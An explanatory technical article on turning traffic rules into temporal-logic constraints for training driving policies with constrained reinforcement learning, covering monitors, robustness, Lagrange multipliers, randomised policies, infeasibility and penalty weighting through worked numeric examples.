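# How the number of formal constraints in a learning objective affects violations and performance

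## From a traffic rule to a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives a number called the *reward* after each action. Training adjusts the program to increase its total reward, or *return*. In automated driving, the program is a *policy*, which maps what the vehicle observes (its speed, the lane markings, the cars around it) to what it does (steer, accelerate, brake). If a developer rewards only progress along the route, training does not encourage the policy to stop at red lights.

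Traffic law can supply that push. Researchers write a rule such as "always keep a safe gap" in a formal language, use software to check each simulated drive against it, and feed the result back into training. One rule is rarely enough, and a traffic code contains hundreds. Suppose a team has trained a policy on three rules (no collisions, stay on the road, keep a safe gap) and retrains it on ten, adding rules such as speed limits and priority at junctions. The seven extra rules might prevent violations that the first three didn't cover, or they might change nothing because the policy already obeyed them. They might also conflict with the old rules, so that the car tailgates more than before or makes hardly any progress along its route. Researchers have seldom run this experiment directly, so much of the evidence on how extra rules affect violations and progress has to come from proofs about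 constrained optimisation and from experiments with other aims.

### Return under limits

The standard model of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds costs. With $K$ rules there are $K$ costs, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

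$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_{C_k}$ is the expected cost from rule $k$, and $d_k$ is the limit the developer sets for that rule. A rule with such a limit is a *constraint*. Both expectations usually discount future steps by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 per step. If the discounted costs are multiplied by $1-\gamma$, $J_{C_k}$ becomes a weighted average cost per step. With this scaling, if a rule's cost is 1 at each violating step and 0 otherwise, a limit of 0.02 allows violations at about one step in fifty, with early steps counting for more. The limit applies to an average over many drives, so a policy can satisfy it and still break the rule badly on a single drive.

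*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training driving policies and defines the problem in two ways that are not equivalent. The basic definition adds the $K$ costs into one weighted sum with a single pooled budget, while the training procedure keeps a separate limit for each rule. If rules against tailgating and crossing lane lines have equal weight and a limit of 0.02 each, the pooled budget is 0.04. A policy that tailgates at a rate of 0.04 and never crosses a line stays within that budget but exceeds the separate limit for tailgating. Adding another rule to the pooled version adds a term to the sum and increases the budget, but the number of constraints stays at one.

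### Two driving rules in symbols

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for true-or-false statements about sequences. Its building blocks are propositions, facts that hold or fail at a given moment, such as "the light is green". The usual connectives "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and "if … then" ($\rightarrow$) join them, and temporal operators spread them over time: $\mathbf{G}$ for "always", $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually", $\mathbf{X}$ for "at the next step" and $\mathbf{U}$ for "until". The simplest driving rule fits in one line:

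$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{collision}$$

In words, at every step of the drive it is false that the car is in a collision.

Keeping a safe gap takes more work, because another driver can destroy the gap by pulling in front. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote the German version of the rule with an exception for this case. With their predicates abbreviated, it reads

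$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{behind} \wedge \neg\,\mathbf{O}_{[0,\,3\,\text{s}]}\,\text{cut-in begins} \;\rightarrow\; \text{gap} > d_{\text{safe}}\big).$$

The operator $\mathbf{O}$ means "at least once in the past", here within the last three seconds. The rule therefore requires the car to keep more than the safe distance from another car ahead in the same lane, unless that car began to cut in during the last three seconds. This exception gives the driver time to restore the gap.

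The safe distance is the following car's braking distance, minus the braking distance of the car ahead, plus the distance the following car covers before it reacts. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the following car brakes at 10 m/s², the car ahead brakes at 10.5 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds. With both cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), this gives 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres. If the car ahead is travelling at 25 m/s, the safe distance rises to about 24 metres.

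The three-second window goes beyond textbook LTL, which can express the order of events but not the time between them. Maierhofer and colleagues used metric temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to the operators. But if a simulator advances in fixed steps, three seconds becomes a fixed number of steps, and Lercher, Reisenberg and Althoff point out in *Efficiently Ensuring Traffic Rule Compliance of Motion Plans by Incorporating Scenario Knowledge* that the German rules then have an equivalent form in LTL.

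Signal temporal logic (STL) also has time intervals, and its building blocks are inequalities over measured quantities, such as "gap minus 11 metres is at least zero". Compliance with a rule can therefore be expressed as a number instead of just true or false. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) say this is why STL suits motion planning better than plain LTL, where engineers have to invent a separate measure of how badly a car broke a rule.

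### Robustness, with numbers

The number is called *robustness*, and it is the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a formula (positive) or violates it (negative). For a single inequality, robustness is the signed distance to the threshold. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

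Suppose a car follows another and records the gap once a second. To keep the arithmetic short, hold the required distance at 11 metres.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Margin over 11 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | +3 |
| 1 | 12.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 10 | −1 |
| 3 | 11.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 13 | +2 |

The rule "always keep at least 11 metres" has robustness −1, the worst margin in the series. "Eventually have at least 11 metres" has robustness +3, the best margin. The collision rule, written as "the gap is always above zero", has robustness +10.

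Joining the two "always" rules with "and" gives the smaller of +10 and −1, which is −1. The collision rule's margin, a comfortable 10 metres at the closest approach, has no effect on the result. The same would happen with ten rules in one formula, because the standard definition keeps only the worst margin. It also compares metres directly with metres per second unless someone rescales them first. Halder and colleagues list many alternative definitions that average or smooth the margins, each with its own drawbacks.

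In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) used robustness directly as the reward. Their simulated robot arm had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles, and it learned faster and met the specification by a wider margin than with hand-made rewards. But the robustness of a formula depends on the whole trajectory, so the arm received its reward only at the end of each attempt. On a drive of several thousand steps, it is hard to tell from a single reward at the end which second of driving was at fault.

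### From formula to cost

A *monitor* solves this by checking the formula during the drive. It is an automaton, a machine with a finite set of internal states, that reads the trajectory step by step and reports whether the rule is satisfied or violated. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) defines the simplest kind of monitor by a starting state, a table that gives the next state for each possible observation, and a number to output in each state. Software can build the monitor from the formula.

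For the safe-gap rule, the simulator reports the positions and speeds of the cars at every step. A labelling function turns these into propositions: the car is behind another, a cut-in has just begun, the gap is too short. The monitor starts in an ordinary state. When a cut-in begins, it moves through a three-second countdown step by step, then returns to the ordinary state. If the gap is too short while no countdown is running, the monitor enters a violation state and emits a cost. For the drive in the table, the costs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. If the car ahead had begun its cut-in at the two-second mark, all five costs would be 0, because the gap was back above 11 metres a second later.

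Training uses these numbers much as it uses the reward. The policy drives many episodes, and the algorithm averages the costs to estimate $J_{C_k}$ and compares the estimate with $d_k$. It also estimates how much extra cost each action tends to bring later. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, the policy update multiplies that second estimate by a weight, called the multiplier, and subtracts the result from the corresponding estimate for reward. The multiplier rises while the estimated $J_{C_k}$ is above $d_k$ and falls while it is below. If braking half a second earlier in dense traffic tends to be followed by lower cost, the policy becomes more likely to do it.

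The policy needs the information that the monitor tracks. A gap of 10 metres has a cost of 0 one second after a cut-in but a cost of 1 ten seconds after it, and a policy whose only input is the gap cannot distinguish the two cases. The standard remedy is to add the monitor's internal state to the policy's input. Adalat and Belardinelli prove that, with this addition, a policy can be optimal without any further memory. Each additional temporal rule has its own monitor state, so the input grows with the number of temporal rules.

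Measured violations depend partly on how long each violation keeps adding to the penalty. Adalat and Belardinelli treat a safety rule, such as stopping at red lights, as permanently broken after the first violation, so their monitor emits a fixed penalty for the rest of the drive. Zhang and colleagues instead count violation events and divide by the total number of steps. If a car runs one red light at step 101 of 1,000, a lasting penalty of 1 per step adds up to 900, while a one-off penalty adds up to 1. A limit that is generous for one-off penalties can therefore be impossibly strict for lasting ones.

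The second detail concerns rules that contain "eventually". A car that has not yet reached its destination has not broken the rule "eventually arrive", because it may still get there, so no single step counts as the violation. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the cost raised until the car meets the goal. Such a rule adds some cost to every trip, even a perfect one, so including it raises the total cost even if the driving stays the same.

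### Reward term, constraint or filter

A developer can use the monitor's output in three places. One is the reward, where the developer subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation and trains as usual. This is easy to do with any algorithm, but the developer has to decide in advance how many metres of progress one violation is worth. The method also doesn't guarantee any particular violation rate, because a well-trained policy will commit violations if they increase its total reward even after the penalty.

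A traffic rule can also be written as a constraint in the CMDP. The developer sets how much violation is tolerable, and training searches for the penalty weight that keeps violations within that limit. The limit is easier to explain to a regulator than a penalty weight, but unlike a weight, it may turn out to be impossible to meet.

Rules can also filter a policy's actions, either during training or afterwards. In one version, called shielding, a verified component checks each proposed action and replaces any that would break a rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a simple case in which a planner detects a no-passing zone and removes overtaking from the available manoeuvres. A filter can give strong guarantees as long as its model of the world is right. Zhang and colleagues object that filtering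 narrows what the policy can explore and shifts the data it learns from. Because a filter doesn't change the objective, only rules added as reward terms or constraints count towards the number of rules in the objective.

### Where the rules come from

Traffic codes are written for people, and their vagueness is partly deliberate because courts need room to judge. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) wrote that nobody had yet produced a consistent set of machine-readable rules for even one driving domain, and they began writing one in LTL. Maierhofer and colleagues, working on German interstates in the same period, used four steps. They extracted the rules from statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, restated each one in precise ordinary language that a lawyer could check, identified the predicates, such as "in the same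 lane", and then wrote the formula. Their paper contains nine rules, four general and five specific to interstates.

British work began from *The Highway Code*, which marks its many legal requirements with the words "MUST" or "MUST NOT"; the rest of its rules are advice. In *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher put the Code's 14 rules for road junctions into LTL. In their version of Rule 170, roughly, the vehicle watches for other road users until nobody is crossing and there is a safe gap, after which it may eventually enter the junction. Unlike the German formula, this one leaves "safe gap" as a bare proposition, so someone still has to decide how many metres it means. Alves and colleagues also use the same symbol for any situation that calls for extra care. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) covers junction rules 170 to 183 in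 a restricted form of English that a computer can execute. It separates the "MUST" rules from the others, a distinction that a plain list of ten constraints would lose.

Intersections show why these collections grow quickly. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, has only five main rules, which cover stop signs, traffic lights, right before left, priority and left turns. But these rules rely on a table of 16 traffic signs, most of which have a separate priority for going left, straight on or right. The priority rule also distinguishes cases by where each of two vehicles is heading, and the printed formula omits some combinations to save space. The rules are this detailed even though the paper leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and buses.

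Many rules also apply once for every other vehicle in range. Lercher and colleagues write out the safe-gap rule for two cars ahead and get two copies of the formula; with eight cars there would be eight. The German speed rule is a single line in the list but contains four limits, set by the road, the field of view, the type of vehicle and the need to brake gently for what lies ahead. Another team might count these as four constraints, so a count of three or ten rules means little without a definition of a single rule. Manas and colleagues note that researchers usually start with a subset of a traffic code because encoding all of it is laborious.

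Maierhofer and colleagues checked their interstate rules on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, each observed for several seconds. The safe-gap rule held for 62.9% of vehicles, the speed rule for 77.9% and the rule against unnecessary braking for 94.9%, while five others held for 99% or more. Only 36.6% of vehicles met all eight. The separate failure rates add up to about 65 failures per 100 vehicles, and about 63 vehicles in 100 broke at least one rule, so hardly any vehicle can have broken two, and the tailgaters and speeders were mostly different drivers. Nobody had trained these drivers on the formulas, so the figures cannot show how a policy would respond to extra rules. But for any fixed set of drives, including a policy's, the share that meets every rule can only fall or stay level as the list gets longer.

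### Binding, redundant and conflicting constraints

Whether adding another rule changes the training result depends on how that rule relates to the task and to the existing rules. Three terms describe the main cases.

- A constraint is *binding* if it holds with no slack and limits the return at the optimum, as a speed limit does on an empty road when the reward is progress.
- A constraint is *redundant* if the others already imply it, so that adding it leaves the allowed policies unchanged; a ban on exceeding 60 km/h is redundant beside an equally strict ban on exceeding 50.
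- Constraints are *conflicting* if some situation makes it impossible to meet them all, or if their updates to the policy oppose one another.

Halder and colleagues describe two requirements that conflict only in some scenes. A vehicle can stay within its lane boundaries and make progress on a clear road, but it cannot do both when a broken-down car blocks the lane. Engineers who foresee such conflicts can set a rule hierarchy, which determines which rule takes priority. They can also check for conflicts before training, which is one of the uses that *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes for a machine-readable highway code.

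A rule can also constrain the car in only some scenes. Lercher and colleagues give the example of right before left, which the car satisfies whatever it does if no vehicle is approaching from the right. A policy that trains mostly at such junctions will incur almost no cost from the rule, so it will learn almost nothing from it.

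## What one more constraint does to the best possible policy

Suppose training always finds the best policy that the constraints allow. Adding a constraint then changes only which policies are allowed. Real algorithms fall short of this, and an extra constraint can also make the best allowed policy harder to find.

Let $\Pi$ be the set of all candidate policies, and let $F_k$ be the part of it that keeps within the limit of rule $k$. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the allowed policies as those that meet every limit, which makes them the overlap of these parts:

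$$F_1 \cap F_2 \cap \dots \cap F_K.$$

Rule $K+1$ brings in one more part, $F_{K+1}$. It can remove policies from the overlap but cannot put any in.

An extra constraint can never raise the best return. The best policy under $K+1$ constraints also meets the first $K$, so it was already available under those $K$ alone. The best return under $K$ constraints is therefore at least as high as the best return under $K+1$.

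A redundant rule removes no policies, so it leaves the best return unchanged. The best return also stays the same when a rule removes only policies that were not the best. For example, a ban on driving through a park rules out many routes, but it doesn't change the shortest travel time if the main road is faster. An unchanged return therefore doesn't prove that a rule is redundant.

The proof assumes that the reward, the old limits and the set of candidate policies $\Pi$ stay fixed. If a team adds a temporal rule and also feeds the state of the rule's monitor to the policy, $\Pi$ grows and the proof no longer applies.

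### Four driving styles and three rules

In a small example, a car has four driving styles, each with its own progress per trip and share of steps that violate each of three rules.

| Style | Progress | Speeding | Close following | Impeding traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A policy picks a style at the start of each trip with fixed probabilities, so its progress and violation rates are weighted averages of the rows. Each rule the team includes in training has a limit of 0.1.

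Without rules, the best policy always drives in style A and makes progress of 10. The speeding rule allows A on at most one trip in ten, and B is the best choice for the other nine, which gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. The gap rule, which limits close following, allows A and B together on at most one trip in ten. The best policy then uses A on that trip and C on the rest, for 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. Three rules make eight possible lists:

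| Rules in training | Best mix | Progress | Speeding | Close following | Impeding traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Impeding | A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Speeding | 10% A, 90% B | 8.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Speeding, impeding | 10% A, 90% B | 8.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gap | 10% A, 90% C | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Speeding, gap | 10% A, 90% C | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Gap, impeding | No allowed policy | – | – | – | – |
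| All three | No allowed policy | – | – | – | – |

The effect of the speeding rule depends on when the team adds it. If it comes first, it cuts speeding from 1 to 0.1 and reduces progress by 1.8. If it comes after the gap rule, it changes nothing, because the gap rule already limits A and B together to a tenth of trips, and so limits A to at most a tenth. The gap rule reduces progress by 3.6 if it comes first and by 1.8 if it comes after the speeding rule. This dependence on order makes it hard to determine how much each rule contributes in an experiment.

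The speeding rule is redundant here only because of how the limits are set. If the team loosened the gap limit to 0.2, the gap rule alone would allow speeding on a fifth of trips and progress of 6.8. Adding the speeding rule with a limit of 0.1 would then cut progress to 6.6.

Adding the impeding rule to the speeding rule leaves the best policy unchanged for a different reason. The impeding rule shrinks the set of allowed policies by ruling out always driving in style D, but no good policy does that anyway.

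When all rules share one budget, as in the basic definition of Zhang and colleagues, adding a rule can raise the best possible return if the budget grows too. With only the speeding rule and a budget of 0.1, the best policy's progress is 8.2. If the impeding rule is added and the shared budget rises to 0.2, the best policy uses the entire budget for speeding. It chooses A on 20% of trips and B on 80%, which raises progress to 8.4 and doubles speeding. With a separate limit for each rule, progress and speeding would both have stayed the same.

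### The price of a constraint

The gap rule's limit can be treated as a dial. At a limit of $d$, the best policy uses style A for a share $d$ of trips and C for the rest, so the best return is $10d + 6(1-d) = 6 + 4d$. Loosening the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 therefore gains 0.04 in progress. The slope, 4, is the price of the constraint, and in general it equals the rule's multiplier $\lambda_k^*$ at the optimum:

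$$\frac{\partial R^*}{\partial d_k} = \lambda_k^*,$$

where $R^*$ is the best return under the current limits. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) derives this relation and uses the economists' term, *shadow price*. Its units are return per unit of violation. For the speeding rule alone, the best return is $8 + 2d$, so the price is 2.

The same number works as a penalty. If the developer subtracts 4 units of progress for each unit of close following, style A scores 10 − 4 = 6, B scores 4, C scores 6 and D scores 0. A and C tie, so the policy gains nothing by exceeding the limit on close following.

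A condition called complementary slackness connects the prices to the limits:

$$\lambda_k^*\,\big(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi^*)\big) = 0.$$

At least one of the two factors, the Lagrange multiplier and the gap between the policy and the limit, must be zero. If the best policy $\pi^*$ stays below a limit, loosening that limit slightly gains nothing, so its multiplier is zero. If the multiplier is positive, the policy must be at the limit. But a policy can also be at the limit when the multiplier is zero, as when a speed limit happens to equal the best speed for the car without a limit.

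Multipliers are harder to interpret when rules overlap. With the speeding and gap rules both at 0.1, tightening the speeding limit to 0.05 lowers progress from 6.4 to 6.3, which suggests a multiplier of 2. Loosening it to 0.15 changes nothing, which suggests a multiplier of 0. Both are correct because the slope is different on each side of 0.1. Any multipliers that add up to 4, with at least 2 on the gap rule, satisfy the conditions for an optimum. According to the robotics textbook, redundant constraints can make individual multipliers ambiguous in this way. The team could delete the speeding rule without changing the best policy, so a multiplier of 2 on that rule is not evidence that it is needed.

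*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off between progress and compliance in a trained planner. The planner was a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, fine-tuned on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark built from recorded scenes. One run rewarded an equally weighted sum of four scores: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction, and a combined score for progress, comfort and similar aims. Another run kept the combined score as the reward and turned the other three into constraints, each with a violation limit of 1%.

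With constraints, the planner stayed on the drivable area in 92.8% of real test scenes, up from 66.1%, and avoided at-fault collisions in 95.7%, up from 90.8%. Its progress score fell from 0.954 to 0.796. Both runs used the same three rules, so the drop in progress comes from stricter enforcement rather than from adding rules, though some of it may also come from imperfect training.

### Why the best policy may have to toss a coin

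An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, one that always takes the same action in a given state. Roy and colleagues note that this is not true in general when there are constraints. Under the gap rule, only styles C and D stay within the limit on their own, and the better of them makes progress of 6. Mixing in style A on one trip in ten raises average progress to 6.4.

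With finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy has at most $K$ randomisations in total. Guo and Song (2011), in *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces*, count one randomisation for each state in which the policy chooses at random between two actions, two for each state in which it chooses among three, and so on. The usual source for the bound is Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) cites to bound the random choices in a medical trial.

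The bound comes from counting entries in a table called an *occupation measure*. For each state and action, the table gives the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the policy takes that action in that state. The return and every cost are weighted sums of these entries, so finding the best policy is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

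Suppose the car visits all $S$ states. The program has $S$ equations, which balance the flow into and out of each state, and $K$ limits. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with at most as many non-zero entries as it has equations and limits, here $S + K$. Every state needs one non-zero entry for an action the car takes there, so at most $K$ entries remain for the extra actions that make the policy random. Each limit that the policy meets with slack lowers this maximum by one. If there are ten limits and the policy meets only two of them without slack, it needs at most two extra actions.

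Similar bounds hold in other settings. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with $K$ limits on long-run averages, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most $K$ states, provided every deterministic policy keeps returning to a single connected group of states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* extends the discounted result to infinitely many states, if they can be listed one by one.

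Guo and Song also prove that, under some technical conditions, an optimal policy is a mixture of at most $K+1$ deterministic policies. With a speeding limit of 0.05 and a gap limit of 0.1, the best mix in the example uses three styles: 5% A, 5% B and 90% C. With both limits at 0.1, two styles are enough.

The best policy under the gap rule drives nine trips with a safe gap and then speeds and tailgates for an entire trip, because the limit applies to the average. A developer who objects to this can set the limit to zero, but that leaves only style C and reduces progress by another 0.4.

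Knowing the right penalty weights isn't always enough to find the right mix. At a weight of 4, styles A and C are equally good, and so is every mixture of them, including ones that break the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three locations. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions while maximizing its time at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability at every location is optimal and gives each location a third of the time. A deterministic policy always leaves the base in the same direction and never reaches the other region. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that no fixed weighting of the three rewards guarantees that the agent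 learns the right policy.

### Tightening a limit and adding a rule

The best return has a regular shape as the limits change. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that it is *concave*. For any two sets of limits $d$ and $d'$ and any share $\mu$ between 0 and 1,

$$R^*\big(\mu d + (1-\mu) d'\big) \;\ge\; \mu R^*(d) + (1-\mu) R^*(d').$$

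The proof mixes the best policies for the two sets of limits. Before each trip, the policy for $d$ is chosen with probability $\mu$, and the other policy is chosen otherwise. The average costs then meet the averaged limits, and the average return equals the right-hand side of the inequality. Paternain and colleagues use occupation measures to show that a single policy can achieve the same averages without a random choice before each trip, so the best policy for the averaged limits must do at least as well. If no policy can meet one of the two sets of limits, they count the best return for that set as minus infinity, and the inequality still holds.

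Concavity means that each further tightening of a limit lowers the best achievable performance by at least as much as the previous one of the same size. In the example, with the speeding limit held at 0.1, lowering the gap limit from 1, where it has no effect, to 0.1 reduces progress by 2 per unit of the limit. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0 reduces progress by 4 per unit. The rate of loss just after a small tightening therefore overstates what the team would gain by dropping the rule. With a gap limit just below 0.1, applying the rate of 4 back to a limit of 1 gives a gain of about 3.6, but the real gain is about 1.8.

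This result depends on randomised policies. If the car had to use the same style on every trip, its best progress under the gap rule would be 6 for every limit below 1 and would jump to 10 at a limit of 1. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) also rely on randomised policies in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* to prove that the returns of safe policies form a convex set. They leave deterministic policies to future work.

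Concavity describes how the return changes as a limit moves. We can't infer from it how the return changes with the number of rules $K$. In the table of eight lists, for example, two rules can leave progress at 8.2, reduce it to 6.4 or make the problem impossible.

It is still reasonable to expect diminishing returns from a long list of rules. Many driving rules have the same remedy, so a policy that slows down to satisfy one will often satisfy others too. Later rules also have less left to fix. Without rules, the car in the example has a violation rate of 1 for speeding and 1 for close following, or 2 in total. Added rules can't remove more than that, so the average reduction per rule is at most $2/K$ for $K$ rules. But this is only an average, and a rule can still have a much larger effect than the one before it.

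Suppose a car can take one of three routes. The north route is worth 10 and breaks a rule against driving through a school zone. The south route is also worth 10 and breaks a noise rule. The middle route is worth 5 and breaks neither. Both limits are zero, so no violations are allowed. The car can still earn 10 under either rule alone, by going south if only the school-zone rule applies or north if only the noise rule does. With both rules, it has to take the middle route and earns 5 instead of 10.

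Adding either rule alone doesn't lower the best possible policy's performance, but adding the other as well lowers it by 5. The car breaks one rule on every trip whether the list is empty or contains a single rule, and breaks none when it contains both. A team that tested either rule by itself would see no improvement and might drop it.

If the school-zone rule has limit $d_1$ and the noise rule has limit $d_2$, the best return in the example is $5 + 5\min(1, d_1 + d_2)$, which is concave in the limits. Concavity therefore does not rule out a large drop in the best return when a second rule is added.

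### Violations of rules outside the list

A constraint limits only the kind of violation it covers. When the team adds the gap rule, the best policy moves most of its trips to style C, which makes the most progress of the styles that keep a safe gap. Style C also holds up other traffic on half of its steps, so impeding rises from 0 to 0.45. Nothing in the objective discourages this, because the objective doesn't include the impeding rule.

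Including the impeding rule with a loose limit wouldn't prevent the increase either. With a limit of 0.5, impeding could still rise from 0 to 0.45 when the team added the gap rule. A limit only caps violations, so the best policy can include more of them, up to that cap, if they increase progress.

Violations of rules outside the constraint list can also fall. Girgis and colleagues left traffic lights out of their constraints because the planner almost always obeyed them in early tests. Its compliance with traffic lights in real test scenes rose from 99.3% before fine-tuning to 99.8% after fine-tuning with the other three constraints. Whether such violations rise or fall depends on which behaviour replaces the one that the new constraint forbids.

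The replacement can be a behaviour that no earlier policy used. Neither the best policy without rules nor the best policy with only the speeding rule uses style C. Li, Shu and colleagues similarly note that, in problems with several objectives, removing the unsafe policies from a set of unconstrained optima can miss some of the best safe ones. A team that adds a rule usually can't just choose among the policies it has already trained.

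### When no policy is left

Adding the impeding rule to the gap rule makes the problem *infeasible*, meaning no policy meets all the limits. The gap rule forces the car to use C or D on at least 90% of trips. Even if all of those trips use C, the impeding rate is 0.45, above the limit of 0.1.

The return does not fall before the limits become impossible to satisfy. If the team starts with an impeding limit of 1 and gradually tightens it, progress stays at 6.4 until the limit reaches 0.45, and below that no policy satisfies both limits. The team can restore feasibility by loosening either limit, as long as $d_{\text{gap}} + 2\,d_{\text{impeding}} \ge 1$. If the impeding limit stays at 0.1, the gap limit must be at least 0.8, which allows the car to follow too closely on 80% of its steps.

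Whether any policy can satisfy all the rules depends more on the kind of rules than on how many there are. A parked car obeys every speed limit and never runs a red light. If staying parked satisfies every rule on a list, the problem is feasible whether the list has ten rules or a thousand, though even the best allowed policy may make little progress. Rules against impeding traffic, or rules such as "eventually arrive", rule out staying parked.

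Paternain and colleagues prove that penalty weights (Lagrange multipliers) give exactly the best return if some policy meets every limit with room to spare, a requirement called Slater's condition. Li, Shu and colleagues suggest that in driving, a cautious fallback controller that avoids collisions and keeps to strict speed limits could serve as this policy. In the four-style example, D is such a controller. It stays well within the speeding and gap rules but breaks the impeding rule at every step, so it can't be the policy that Slater's condition requires.

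When no policy can satisfy every constraint, no finite multiplier on the constraints can change that. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) uses this to judge how safe a car's current situation is, by learning a separate multiplier for each state. A multiplier of zero means that the constraint is inactive, a finite positive value means that the car is on the boundary of safety, and a value above a chosen threshold is treated as infinite and means that the state is unsafe.

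A team that sees a limit violated after training may not know whether any policy could have met it. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names two causes of infeasibility: badly designed constraints and a policy that has not been optimized well enough. The planner of Girgis and colleagues had a target of 99% for staying on the drivable area and reached 92.8% in the real test scenes. A rule-based planner with privileged information about the scene reached 98.8%, which shows that much better compliance was possible, at least with that extra information. For avoiding at-fault collisions, the rule-based planner reached only 94.4%, which does not show whether any policy could have met the 99% target in those scenes.

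## Weighing many rules against the task

A reinforcement learning algorithm maximises a single number, so before it can train on traffic rules, each rule needs a penalty for violations, expressed in units of reward. Ten rules need ten penalties, and the right penalty for one rule depends on which other rules are included. A developer can fix the penalties before training or let the algorithm adjust them during training.

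### Fixed penalties

With fixed prices, the policy maximises the return minus a weighted sum of costs:

$$J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, J_{C_k}(\pi).$$

Suppose all three rules (speeding, close following and impeding traffic) have the same weight $w$. Driving style A then scores $10 - 2w$, B scores $8 - w$, C scores $6 - 0.5w$ and D scores $-w$.

| Weight | A | B | C | D | Best style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
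| 1 | 8 | 7 | 5.5 | −1 | A |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | −3 | B |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | −5 | C |

No weight produces a policy that satisfies every rule. Style A speeds and follows too closely, B follows too closely, and C holds up traffic. Weights above 5 don't help, because D holds up traffic even more than C does.

Suppose the team starts with only the speeding and gap rules, each with a weight of 3. Style C scores 6 and B scores 5, so the policy drives in style C and never follows too closely. If the team adds the impeding rule with the same weight, C drops to 4.5 while B stays at 5. The policy then switches to B and always follows too closely, but its progress rises from 6 to 8. Under fixed penalties, an extra rule can therefore raise the return of the best policy, which cannot happen with separate limits.

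If training finds the best policy each time, adding a rule can't increase violations of that rule, but there is no similar guarantee for the older rules. Let $F$ be the old objective, $\pi$ its best policy, and $\pi'$ the best policy after the team adds a rule with cost $C$ and weight $w$. Then $F(\pi) \ge F(\pi')$ and $F(\pi') - wJ_C(\pi') \ge F(\pi) - wJ_C(\pi)$. Adding the two inequalities gives $J_C(\pi') \le J_C(\pi)$.

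In a simulation by Girgis and colleagues, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava. Some runs also penalized it for a low battery. In one version of their algorithm, adding the battery penalty made the agent step on lava more often, unless the lava penalty was very large. In another version, the battery penalty didn't affect how often the agent stepped on lava.

Weights that suit each rule alone can also be wrong together. At a limit of 0.1, the right weight is 2 for the speeding rule alone and 4 for the gap rule alone. With both rules at those weights, styles A and B each score 4 and C scores 6, so the policy always drives in style C and makes progress of 6. A policy that used the allowed 10% of violations would make progress of 6.4. Some developers instead choose weights to express priority. The driving benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026), for example, uses powers of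 two.

### Sum, average, minimum or product

When a developer sums the penalties, each rule keeps its full weight as more rules are added, but the total can become very large. Averaging limits the total by dividing it by the number of rules, which reduces the weight of each one. With a weight of 5 on the gap rule alone, the policy chooses style C. If the same weight is spread evenly over three rules, each gets 5/3. Style A then scores 6.7, B 6.3 and C 5.2, so the policy chooses A, speeding and following too closely on every trip.

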